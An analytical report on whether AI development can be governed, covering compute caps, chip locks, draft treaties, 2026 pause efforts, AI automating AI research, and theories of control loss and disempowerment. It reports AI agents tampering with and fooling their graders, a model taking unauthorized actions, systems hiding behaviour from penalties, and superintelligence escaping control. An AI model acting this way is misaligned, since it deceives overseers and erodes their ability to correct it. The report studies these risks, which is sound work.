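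Zimmerman (2026), a start-up founder and investor writing in Palladium Magazine, reaches a more optimistic conclusion from a similar starting point. He grants that the tech tree has a logic of its own, but argues that people decide which technologies to develop because they give technology its purposes and supply the effort. As with Narayanan's remark about the environment that "we" control, much depends on who decides. Zimmerman writes as if humanity acted as one, whereas O'Sullivan complains that most people have no part in developing technology.

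The critics are right that people make these decisions and should answer for them. "Someone else would have built it" is a very convenient claim for the person making it, and nobody can check it at the time. But naming the people who decide doesn't show that any of them could stop the race alone. In the first version of the game, both developers can be named and are free to hold back, but one that does so only gives its rival the lead.

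O'Sullivan's own best example supports this reply. In November 2023 OpenAI's board, which had the formal power to run the company, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, OpenAI's main funder, offered to hire them along with Altman. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had voted to remove him lost their seats. O'Sullivan concludes that profit mattered more than the company's mission. The episode also shows that a few people at the top can do little when staff and money can move to a competitor.

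Whether talk of inevitability matters depends on the developers' incentives. If racing is the better choice whatever the other side does, such talk doesn't change the result. But if each developer would hold back as long as it trusted its rival to do the same, being told repeatedly that the rival will never stop could be enough to start the race. In that case, O'Sullivan is right that calling an outcome inevitable helps bring it about.

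In response to the complaint that describing AGI as inevitable takes away people's power to imagine something else, Dafoe said that giving people a naive picture of what is possible doesn't help them, because they will then waste their effort where competitive pressure will counteract it just as strongly. He works for a company that is trying to build AGI, so critics may fairly suspect that this view suits his employer. Yet he also thinks a few individuals' ideas and character can matter a great deal at critical moments, and gave this as a reason for joining DeepMind.

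O'Sullivan's proposals differ in how much they depend on other people's cooperation. A citizens' assembly could decide whether a city's police may use facial recognition, and no neighbouring city would gain much from choosing differently. Workers could win a say in how software manages them, though employers who refused might save some money. Only one of his proposals, international agreement on limits to the most dangerous research, deals directly with foreign rivals in the race to superintelligence.

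## Whether limits on general AI could be enforced

People control the direction of AI development only if they can carry out their decisions about it. To enforce an international limit on general AI, governments would have to find out who was breaking it and stop them. Nobody can tell from an unfinished model how capable it will be, so most proposals limit compute (the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system), which inspectors can count.

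### Why compute is the lever

A trained AI model is a file of numbers. *The Closing Window* (Peter Barnett, 2026) puts the top openly available models at about one terabyte, small enough for a portable hard drive. (Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, which Karnofsky criticized in 2012 under its earlier name. He is not the Barnett who co-founded Mechanize.) Anyone who has the file can copy it, and no known method would let a government prove to a rival that it had deleted every copy.

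Chips are much easier to track. Training a leading model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 specialized chips, while running the finished model takes only a few. Inspectors therefore have a far better chance of preventing a dangerous model than of containing one that already exists.

Few companies can make these chips. Aguirre points out that only ASML builds the machines that etch them, TSMC manufactures the vast majority, and a handful of other companies, such as Nvidia, design them. A government can start tracing the chips through these companies' sales records.

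Aguirre compares large amounts of compute to enriched uranium, because both are scarce, expensive and hard to produce. Kapoor and Narayanan say that AI has no such bottleneck. Each side is right about a different stage, since chips are a bottleneck for anyone training a new leading model but not for someone who has stolen a finished one.

Even the first bottleneck may not last. Barnett lists three threats to it: smuggling, legal sales to more and more countries, and distributed training, in which a developer links many small groups of chips in different places. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, so he wants governments to start tracking chips now, even if they don't yet want to restrict anything.

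### Reporting, caps and locks on chips

In the first step of Aguirre's scheme, developers would tell a regulator how much compute went into any model that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train or runs at more than 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. He estimates that the second figure corresponds to about 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

Governments would then impose two caps, which they could adjust later. The first would limit how capable a system can become by capping all the computation behind a model's output, including its training, at 10²⁷ FLOP. That is 50 times Aguirre's estimate for GPT-4 and more than any existing model had used as of March 2025. The second would limit how fast a system can work by capping its computation in operation at 10²⁰ FLOP per second, or roughly 100,000 H100s.

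The rules for counting compute matter as much as the size of the cap. If a developer trains a small model on a larger model's answers, the small model's total includes the compute used to train the larger one. Otherwise, the developer could transfer much of an oversized model's ability to a small one and report only the small one's training. But trial models that people examine and discard don't count, so a company could still do a great deal of research under the cap.

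Aguirre would use the chips themselves to check the reports. Each chip would contain a secret key for signing messages and run only with permission from a "governor", by default the company that sold the chip. The governor would license a limited amount of computation at a time and could switch the chip off by withholding the next licence. It could also restrict which other chips the chip connects to, and check the chip's location by timing its replies. If a signed reply comes back within a thousandth of a second, the chip can't be more than 150 kilometres away, because the signal can't travel faster than light.

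Phones already have similar locks, and Aguirre says the relevant chips can support a first version. Others doubt that software locks would stop a determined owner, who could refuse to install the update. Inspectors might therefore need to visit the chips in person, which is much more intrusive than the remote system he describes.

Aguirre proposes that the United States act first, by asking companies to stop any training that might exceed the cap and setting up a licensing system within about a year. It would then negotiate with China and other countries that make advanced chips, and together they would create an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

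### Making developers pay for harm

New regulations take years to pass, so in the meantime Aguirre proposes strict liability for AI systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent. Victims normally have to show that the developer was at fault, but under strict liability the developer would have to pay for harm even if it had been careful. Executives would be personally liable for gross negligence, and judges could order a developer to stop dangerous work.

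Under Aguirre's proposal, a developer could avoid strict liability by showing an approved auditor or agency that its system is weak (below expert level at its intended tasks), narrow (built for a fixed and limited set of tasks) or passive (barely able to act without a person). The proposal would also exempt systems that use less than a tenth of the compute cap and systems with strong enough safety guarantees.

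The exemption for passive systems covers only those that would still be unable to do much by themselves after "modest modification", and many chatbots are easy to turn into agents. Few of the leading general-purpose models of 2026 would qualify. AlphaFold and a driverless car would both count as narrow.

Strict liability would weaken the economic case for agents, because a faster agent is less attractive if its maker has to pay for everything that goes wrong. It would do less to prevent the worst disasters, since a company can't pay out more than it has. Aguirre agrees that preventing large-scale harm ultimately requires regulation.

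Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also wants both regulation and liability, but only ordinary liability. In a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei writes that companies should be responsible for harm when they "fail to exercise reasonable care". Under that rule, a company that built full AGI with reasonable care would owe nothing even if the AGI caused harm.

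### A stricter draft treaty

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose banning training above a thousandth of Aguirre's cap. They and their co-author Peter Barnett work at MIRI, and the plan was presented at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. They think superintelligence could kill everyone, and want to postpone it, possibly for decades, until researchers can build it safely.

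| | Aguirre | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on training | Above 10²⁷ FLOP | Above 10²⁴ FLOP, or 10²³ for further training of an existing model |
| Lower threshold | Reporting from 10²⁵ FLOP | Inspection and approval from 10²² FLOP |
| Limit on running models | 10²⁰ FLOP per second | None on the use of existing models |
| Research into better algorithms | No general ban | Ban on research that advances general AI |
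| Narrow AI | Exempt from strict liability | Free below 10²² FLOP, with possible exceptions above |
| Who starts | The United States, then an international agency | A coalition led by the United States and China |

The treaty text in the longer 2025 version of *An International Agreement* defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors could not safely test a model for that ability, so Scher and colleagues add a presumption that anyone who trains a model beyond the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. Inspectors would need to determine only how much compute a model used and whether its developer had a permit, not whether the model was narrow or general.

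For a training run between the two thresholds, American and Chinese inspectors would have to be on site and approve the run in writing. The developer would have to show them its code and data and use only techniques from an approved list.

A narrow system like AlphaFold would need no permission, since by Aguirre's estimates it took about one-fiftieth of the compute at the lower threshold. A technical body could also make exceptions for self-driving cars, medical technology and safety tests, even above 10²⁴ FLOP. People could keep using the general-purpose models that existed when the treaty came into force, so they would not be limited to narrow tools. Some of these models took far more compute than the treaty would allow for a new one. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

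Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their proposal, people would go without some useful AI, the United States would give up its technological lead, inspections could leak secrets, and industry and financial markets would suffer. Governments could also abuse their new powers to monitor data centres and keep track of researchers. They reply that superintelligence might give a handful of people far more power than any inspector would have. Whether that justifies the surveillance depends on how close superintelligence is. Someone who agrees with Newport that nobody knows how to build it would think the proposal gives up a lot for little protection.

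They also admit that the treaty could fail, since a country might stay outside it or run a secret project. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, it might gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If both countries paused but didn't enforce the limit elsewhere, they would probably gain a couple of years. Enforcement would start with diplomacy and sanctions, and could escalate to other ways of disrupting a rogue project.

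Parts of the plan have precedents. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, and a later protocol bans laser weapons designed to blind people. As Scher and colleagues say, such precedents show that governments can agree to similar measures, but they don't show that these measures would stop superintelligence. They also acknowledge that the political will for their treaty doesn't exist yet.

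### How a cap erodes

Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same level of ability with less compute. If the amount needed falls *r*-fold every year, a model that takes C₀ today will take this much after *t* years:

C(*t*) = C₀ / *r*ᵗ

Aguirre cites a 2.5-fold yearly gain in efficiency for image recognition. At that rate, what takes 10²⁷ FLOP today would take about 10²⁵ in five years (2.5⁵ is about 98), which is the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A developer that used the full 10²⁷ would by then get what would take about 10²⁹ today. A fixed cap therefore allows more capable systems every year, even if everyone complies with it.

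Estimates for language models range from 2 to 6 in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) and from 3 to 60 in the studies that Peter Barnett cites.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Source of the rate | Compute that does the work of 10²⁷ FLOP after five years | Time until a hundredth is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | *International AI Safety Report 2026*, low end | 3 × 10²⁵ | 6.6 years |
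| 2.5-fold | Aguirre, for image recognition | 1 × 10²⁵ | 5.0 years |
| 3-fold | Scher and colleagues | 4 × 10²⁴ | 4.2 years |
| 6-fold | *International AI Safety Report 2026*, high end | 1.3 × 10²³ | 2.6 years |
| 60-fold | Peter Barnett, high end | 1.3 × 10¹⁸ | 1.1 years |

The 60-fold rate is very unlikely to last five years, because the compute needed would then fall to 1.3 × 10¹⁸ operations, which a single H100 can do in about 22 minutes. But little more than a year at that rate would undermine a cap.

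The rates are hard to measure. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models that used similar amounts of training compute and found that capability rose by between 0.1 and 1.6 units a year on its scale.

A cap on training compute might also slow the algorithmic progress that would otherwise weaken it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the algorithmic gains between 2017 and 2023 to the switch to the transformer design and a better balance between a model's size and its training data. It finds that both changes help more as training runs get larger. If this is right, some of the apparently steady improvement in algorithms comes from using more compute, and would slow if the largest training runs stopped growing. The finding relies partly on extrapolation, so designing a treaty around it would be risky.

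Regulators could keep lowering the cap, as Aguirre suggests, but only until it covered hardware they couldn't monitor. The draft treaty would let anyone own up to 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, without being monitored. Running at full speed, these chips would take two years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP. But if algorithms became three times as efficient each year, after four years the same chips could train an equally capable model in nine days.

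That is why Scher and colleagues want to restrict research, though they call this "normally a bad idea". They also worry about sudden advances, because by one estimate the transformer alone cut the compute needed 7.2-fold, equal to about two years of progress at the usual rate. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, so governments could check on them through interviews and whistleblowers. Peter Barnett warns that these checks would be far less effective if AI systems could do the research themselves.

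Aguirre's cap may already be out of date for another reason. The compute used for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. If the largest model of March 2025 used a tenth of the cap, the largest models would have passed it around August 2026 at that rate.

### Attempts to slow down in 2026

In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter that eventually had 1,386 signatories. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They wanted the option to slow down and said the world lacked the tools to do so. They also wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Their account, which comes from inside the competing companies, closely resembles the racing game. If they were right, nobody controlled the overall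 pace of AI development that summer.

Individual companies could still stop part of their own work. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions. Anthropic was the second of the leading laboratories to disclose such a pause. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) adds that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams, and that each reassigned team had to meet security targets before returning to its usual work. But each company was dealing with its own security problems, and neither was withdrawing from the race to develop AI.

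On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on superintelligence. It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, but it is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026) summed up its terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." An accord like this may improve safety inside the companies, but it doesn't give the public a way to stop them.

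In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a stronger law. It would require companies to assess the risks of new frontier models, submit them to outside testing and give independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees have. The government could block dangerous releases and even internal training. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones. Amodei still considers a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he fears authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

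On its own, Anthropic also delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and other safeguards (Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model*, 2026). It also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that would make later ones more capable.

### How much time the delays would buy

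The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants a much longer slowdown, used a model of AI progress to estimate the effects of these measures. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports most of the group's results. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same model to estimate when superintelligence would arrive.

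| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| A 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research; 37 days for superintelligence |
| A 60-day wait for every new model | About 2 months for full automation of AI research, for a wait of 60 to 90 days; 126 days for superintelligence |

The six-week delay gains little time because Anthropic's research continues during it. Waiting periods gain more time because they apply to each successive model, but researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly less capable.

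These are medians from an uncertain forecast, and Lifland thinks the first figure is a little too low. Even if it is five times too low, the delay in training would postpone dangerous capabilities by only about two weeks. That may be long enough to fix some security problems. But Amodei has argued that slowing down could greatly reduce the risk if it gained "even an extra year or two", and none of these measures would gain nearly that much time.

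Limits on research compute might do more than Aguirre's caps because they would also restrict discarded experiments, which the caps allow without limit. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies use no more than 15% of their compute to make AI more capable, with outside auditors checking the figures. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that this would cause a delay of one year. Auditors would have to distinguish capability research from safety research, which would be difficult because the two often use the same methods.

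OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. Developers would agree not to train models with perplexity below a set level until people could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) supports the idea but warns that developers could cheat. For instance, a model that never used the letter Z could be extremely capable but bad at predicting ordinary text, so its perplexity would make it look weaker than it was.

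Both leading companies thus have senior people who say they would accept shared limits. This is encouraging if each company is racing mainly because it expects the other to. Häggström (2026) is unimpressed by Anthropic's offer. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he compares it to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

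### What governments have been willing to do

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gets regulators to serve its interests instead of the public's. Anthropic could benefit if testing and risk assessments cost smaller competitors proportionally more. But the objection is weaker for the waiting period, which would apply to companies with the most advanced models, including Anthropic.

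Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, shares the suspicion but treats it as a reason for regulation. He argues that companies shouldn't set the pace for themselves, noting that Anthropic is leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He thinks regulation can change which uses of technology are profitable, so nothing about AI's future is inevitable. Both objections concern who would be in control, and neither shows that a government couldn't enforce a limit. However, opposition from a presidential adviser makes it less likely that the current government will try.

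The US government can restrain AI companies when it wants to. In June 2026, The Next Web reported that the White House had shut down the release of an Anthropic model. Since 19 November, companies have also needed a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The rule closes a loophole that let Chinese laboratories use Nvidia chips abroad without importing them.

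Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot, a Chinese laboratory, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access completely (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, November 2026). If that estimate is right, governments can slow AI development by controlling chips. But the rule restrains only one side, so American companies can keep racing. The rule could give them more time to be careful, but it could also persuade China that it needs its own chip industry, which would make the supply chain harder to monitor.

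Domestic limits could help somewhat even without China's agreement. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because Chinese companies train their models on American models' answers and could steal American algorithms. But Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, the collective pause Anthropic has discussed would need both the United States and China to take part, with effective verification.

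In his essay, Amodei welcomes White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The draft treaty would require each country to let the other's inspectors into its data centres.

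## How far AI systems now shape their own development

A government can regulate an AI laboratory only through the decisions that its staff still make. AI systems already do much of the work of building new ones, and if they came to do all of it, control of development could pass from people to machines. *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report by Toner, Beers and colleagues, describes two views of this trend. Some observers think it is leading to fully automated research, a rapid rise in capabilities, and less human ability to understand and control AI. Others see it as an ordinary extension of existing software.

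### Four levels of involvement

Much depends on which decisions the AI makes. Suppose that a laboratory wants its next model to be cheaper to train.

| Level | What the AI might do | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Writes code | Program a test that a researcher has described | What to test and what the result means |
| 2. Proposes experiments | Suggest five ways to save computation | Which of them to try |
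| 3. Chooses among research directions | Drop the work on cheaper training and move the chips to a project on better data | What the next model is for |
| 4. Sets goals | Decide that the next model should be a better biologist, or harder to switch off | Nothing, unless they can take the decision back |

A laboratory can hand over the first level to AI systems completely and keep control of the others. The fourth level, setting goals, matters most because it is the first of Chin and colleagues' four aspects of control.

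### Writing code

At Google DeepMind, AI completed 91.3% of code changes as of September 2026, according to Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026). But only 11.9% of requests to add a change to the shared code counted as fully autonomous, meaning the AI needed fewer than three rounds of human instruction. For the other 88.1%, people set the direction, corrected the AI several times or rewrote core parts.

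If both figures describe the same changes, AI wrote and people steered about 79% of them. The cut-off between autonomous and steered changes is somewhat arbitrary. A change that took two instructions counts as autonomous even though a person chose the task, while three one-line corrections make a change count as steered. The 88% could therefore fall quickly if models needed one fewer instruction, even if AI took over none of the decisions people make now.

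Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship, on average, eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. This doesn't mean that research is going eight times as fast, since much of the extra code may be unimportant.

OpenAI's agents do some research tasks well and others poorly. The company published its own measurements in *Research acceleration* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). OpenAI says humans are "still central to AI development".

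### Proposing experiments and choosing directions

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI of whether AI agents can come up with a new method by themselves. The agents had to find an improvement as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. People had invented the technique in that paper, which lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time on experiments, and their best attempt achieved 15% of the technique's gains.

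This early result is based on one technique, and a different one might have suited the agents better. But Epoch AI found similar weaknesses when it gave six recent models tasks from its own work. None of the models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026). They reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

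These are second-level and third-level skills. An AI that can't tell which of its results matter is a poor judge of what to study next, and one that overrates its own work would be a poor judge of rival proposals. So people still have good reason to choose among the experiments that AI proposes.

Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) says that AI agents already control part of the computing resources used to develop the next Gemini models. If the agents decide which experiments get computing time, they are choosing a research direction, because ideas can't be developed without it. If they only move jobs to idle chips, they are doing what scheduling software has done for decades.

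No laboratory has said that it lets AI set the goals of its research. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, has said people will keep overseeing the process. Anthropic defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously, and writes, "We are not there yet".

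AI can also affect development without anyone giving it a decision to make. Companies use test scores to judge which methods work, so a system that interferes with its own test can influence what they build next. In the evaluation that led to the attack on Hugging Face, about 1,200 OpenAI agents devoted much of their activity to understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. OpenAI hadn't promoted them to the third level, but a laboratory that trusted such scores would base its choices on false information.

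### Whether research is speeding up

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (October 2026), a safety report on a new model, concluded that AI research as a whole had not accelerated significantly. It found that AI was automating some of the work while people remained involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) adds that Google DeepMind's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. The company attributed Argon's above-trend score to more compute and organisational investment.

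The following month, Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Google had released four Gemini 4 models in the five weeks to 18 November.

The two statements may both be true, although they sound contradictory. Kavukcuoglu was using the term in a much weaker sense than Anthropic, to mean AI that helps researchers design, train and debug the next models. AI could have taken over a large share of that work, and so contributed a lot to the gains, without making them come faster than usual. He also spoke after three more models had come out. And a company has some reason to play down acceleration in a safety report and to emphasize it in an interview about its products.

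The evidence of acceleration is stronger at Anthropic. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks studying the company's research and development. The team examined data on released and unreleased models, compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain this. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI, which implies that Anthropic would have moved at about 1.2 times its old pace without that help.

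The size of the effect is uncertain. The speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and including models from other laboratories reduced it to 1.4 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders can't check the conclusion properly. METR notes that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

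METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear.

Huxiu expects three such bottlenecks. The first is that some physical processes take a fixed time, which limits the overall speedup (Amdahl's law). If a new model takes 12 months to build, including 4 months of training that AI can't speed up, then making the other 8 months of work ten times faster cuts the total to 4.8 months, only 2.5 times as fast. The second is diminishing returns, because once researchers have found the easy improvements, each further step takes far more experiments and compute. The third is checking whether a new research direction is a good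 one, which has no ready test, although a computer can score a game or a proof automatically. If AI systems judge themselves by a substitute measure, they may learn to exploit it.

The third bottleneck fits the evidence best. The doubling METR found is for well-defined tasks, and Epoch AI's models did badly at work that takes judgement. The other two bottlenecks would limit acceleration, but models arriving 2.5 times as fast would still leave regulators much less time to respond to each one.

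### Aguirre's "control inversion"

If AI did reach the third and fourth levels, could people still take their decisions back? Aguirre (2025), in *Control Inversion*, argues that with superintelligence they could not. He sets five requirements for meaningful human control, and people must be able to do all of the following:

- understand what the system is doing and why;
- change its goals;
- set limits on its behaviour that it will not cross;
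- overrule its decisions;
- shut it down in an emergency.

Aguirre gives three reasons why a superintelligence would fail to meet them. The first is that control is adversarial. People would be trying to restrain something faster, more capable and better at strategy than they are, and their restrictions would eventually fail. This reason assumes that the system's aims conflict with human aims.

The second applies even to a perfectly loyal system. Aguirre compares people to the chief executive of a company that runs 50 times as fast as they do. While the executive sleeps for eight hours, 400 hours pass at the company, or ten working weeks. During a one-hour meeting, the staff wait for more than a working week. According to Clark (2025) in *Import AI 435*, well-meaning employees then find ways to work around the executive, because the company can't function if it has to wait for every decision.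 Clark, who works at Anthropic, finds this "quite persuasive".

Aguirre makes the same point elsewhere by imagining an AGI devoted to carrying out the wishes of a potted fern. The AGI has some detailed notes from the fern and can ask it one question a week. The AGI will have to make most decisions by its own judgement, so it is doubtful whether the fern is in control.

Speed alone doesn't make an AI impossible to control. People who controlled its power supply could pause it every night, and Aguirre's proposed cap on running speed would have a similar effect. A large gap in intelligence is a more serious problem, because slowing a superintelligence down would give people time to read its plans but wouldn't help them understand or judge those plans.

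The third reason is that developers work under conditions that undermine control. They are racing each other, customers save money by delegating, and AI systems might spread on their own. A company that shut its AI down every night would lose business to one that didn't. Unlike the other two reasons, this one doesn't depend on guesses about superintelligence, since users of coding agents already turn off approval requests to save time.

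Aguirre concludes that a superintelligence would absorb power rather than give it to its user as a tool does, and that the first developer to build one would not control it for long. A developer that believed this would have much less reason to race, because in the two-developer game, racing while the other holds back is the best outcome only if the winner keeps control of what it builds.

Aguirre allows that people might be able to control a superintelligence built from formally verified systems, with extreme care and gradual increases in capability, but he thinks this would require a near-complete reversal of current practice. His claim is therefore mostly about developers' current course. Clark adds that earlier warnings, such as those about systems gaming their rewards, have come true, and asks why anyone should assume that Aguirre's predictions are false. That is a reason to take Aguirre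 seriously, but people noticed and studied those failures in systems they could still switch off.

Zeki Doruk Erden, who writes about AI and evolutionary theory, is more hopeful about the first of the five requirements. In *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, Erden (2025) agrees that the internal workings of today's neural networks are incomprehensible, which makes the networks inherently uncontrollable apart from statistical guarantees. But Erden blames the current design method and thinks a different one, based on ideas from developmental biology, could produce systems whose parts engineers can understand and modify. If so, whether people can guide self-improving AI depends partly on how they first choose to build it. Nobody has yet shown that such a design can compete with neural networks, and a laboratory racing its competitors is unlikely to wait for one.

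### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how people could lose control even if no AI system ever seized it. Governments and companies serve people's interests partly because governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. As AI takes over more of these roles, institutions can manage without human cooperation, and people lose the influence that came from being able to refuse it.

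Each step may be reasonable by itself. A ministry that drafts its rules with AI finishes them sooner, and a firm that replaces its analysts with AI saves money. But people's losses in one area lead to losses in others. People who no longer earn much have less influence over politics, and a government that listens to them less has less reason to protect their incomes.

Employees have been one of the few checks on the leading AI laboratories. OpenAI's staff got Sam Altman reinstated in 2023, and employees of several companies wrote the *Pacing the Frontier* letter in 2026. Companies listen to these employees because they are hard to replace. A laboratory whose research was fully automated could ignore its employees, even if its executives still chose every goal.

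Political scientists have long observed a similar danger in states that get most of their money from oil and need little tax from their citizens. The comparison also offers some hope, because Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Institutions that people build while they still have influence can last after the original conditions change, although Norway's government still needs its people for almost everything except the oil.

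### A model of humans and AI evolving together

In November 2026, Lo and Zhao of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, which presents a mathematical model of this kind of dependence. They ask whether AI systems that help people would survive in competition with systems that don't. In the model, AI "reproduces" when people or machines make more copies of it. No AI has to want to reproduce, since systems that get copied more often become more common.

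In the model, each copy of an AI system either helps people, and so copies itself less, or uses all its resources to copy itself. Copies in one lineage share software and computers, so a single failure can affect all of them at once. People can then restore some of the copies, and may favour those that helped them.

A made-up example shows why helping can pay. Suppose that in a normal period each selfish copy becomes three copies and each helpful one becomes two. In a failure every copy goes down, and people restore only the helpful ones. If a share *f* of the copies is helpful in each period, then over nine normal periods and one failure the lineage grows by a factor of:

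(3 − *f*)⁹ × *f*

| Share of copies that help people | Growth over the ten periods |
|---|---|
| None | 0 (the lineage dies out) |
| 10% | 1,451-fold |
| 30% | 2,288-fold |
| 50% | 1,907-fold |
| All | 512-fold |

The lineage grows fastest when 30% of its copies are helpful. Helping people slows its growth a little in good times but helps it survive bad ones.

The insurance is worthwhile only if people restore the right copies and the AI can't restore itself. In the example, the best share of helpful copies would be zero if a quarter or more of the selfish copies also recovered, either because people restored them by mistake or because the AI had learned to repair itself. Lo and Zhao find thresholds for both mistaken restoration and self-repair in their own model. They also find that people can fail to check which systems deserve help, because checking takes effort while everyone enjoys the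 benefits, which tempts people to leave it to others.

Even if some helpfulness survives, there may be too little of it. In the example, 30% suits the AI lineage, but people might need 60%. Lo and Zhao assume that helpful AI makes the human population grow, that selfish AI harms it, and that both effects get stronger as AI becomes more numerous relative to people. Under these assumptions, the human population can eventually disappear if AI can grow without human help. If AI can't restore itself, it never drives the human population to zero, because having fewer people also weakens the AI.

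In the model, strict control doesn't solve the problem. Penalties must be strong enough to discourage selfish behaviour, but if they are too strong and people judge imperfectly, systems that hide their behaviour do better than systems that change it. Once people lift the restrictions, the helpful behaviour gradually disappears unless it still benefits the systems.

The possibility of extinction follows partly from the model's unproven assumption that selfish AI harms people. At present, AI also evolves more like farm animals than wild ones, since companies decide which models to train, sell and retire. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that people still have considerable influence over AI's evolution, and they want people to set up good evaluation and rewards while that lasts. Their model is most useful for showing that AI's dependence on people is a safeguard, and that a laboratory weakens it whenever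 it lets AI systems maintain themselves.

### Bales's doubts

The philosopher Adam Bales is more sceptical that powerful AI would leave people powerless. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), he points out that a simple version of the argument that it would uses "power" in two senses. Power-to is the ability to do things, and power-over is the ability to make others do things. AI systems with goals would have reason to seek power-to, because it helps with almost any goal. But one party's gain in power-to need not be another's loss. For example, a researcher who cures cancer gains power-to by becoming richer, and the patients can also do more than before.

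He then distinguishes three ways in which people could lose power:

- **Domination:** AI has illegitimate power over people.
- **Incapacitation:** people can no longer build good lives for themselves.
- **Disenfranchisement:** humanity no longer has a say in the direction of civilisation.

Humanity could flourish even with little say in the future of civilisation. For example, people might run the Earth well while AI systems settled the rest of the galaxy.

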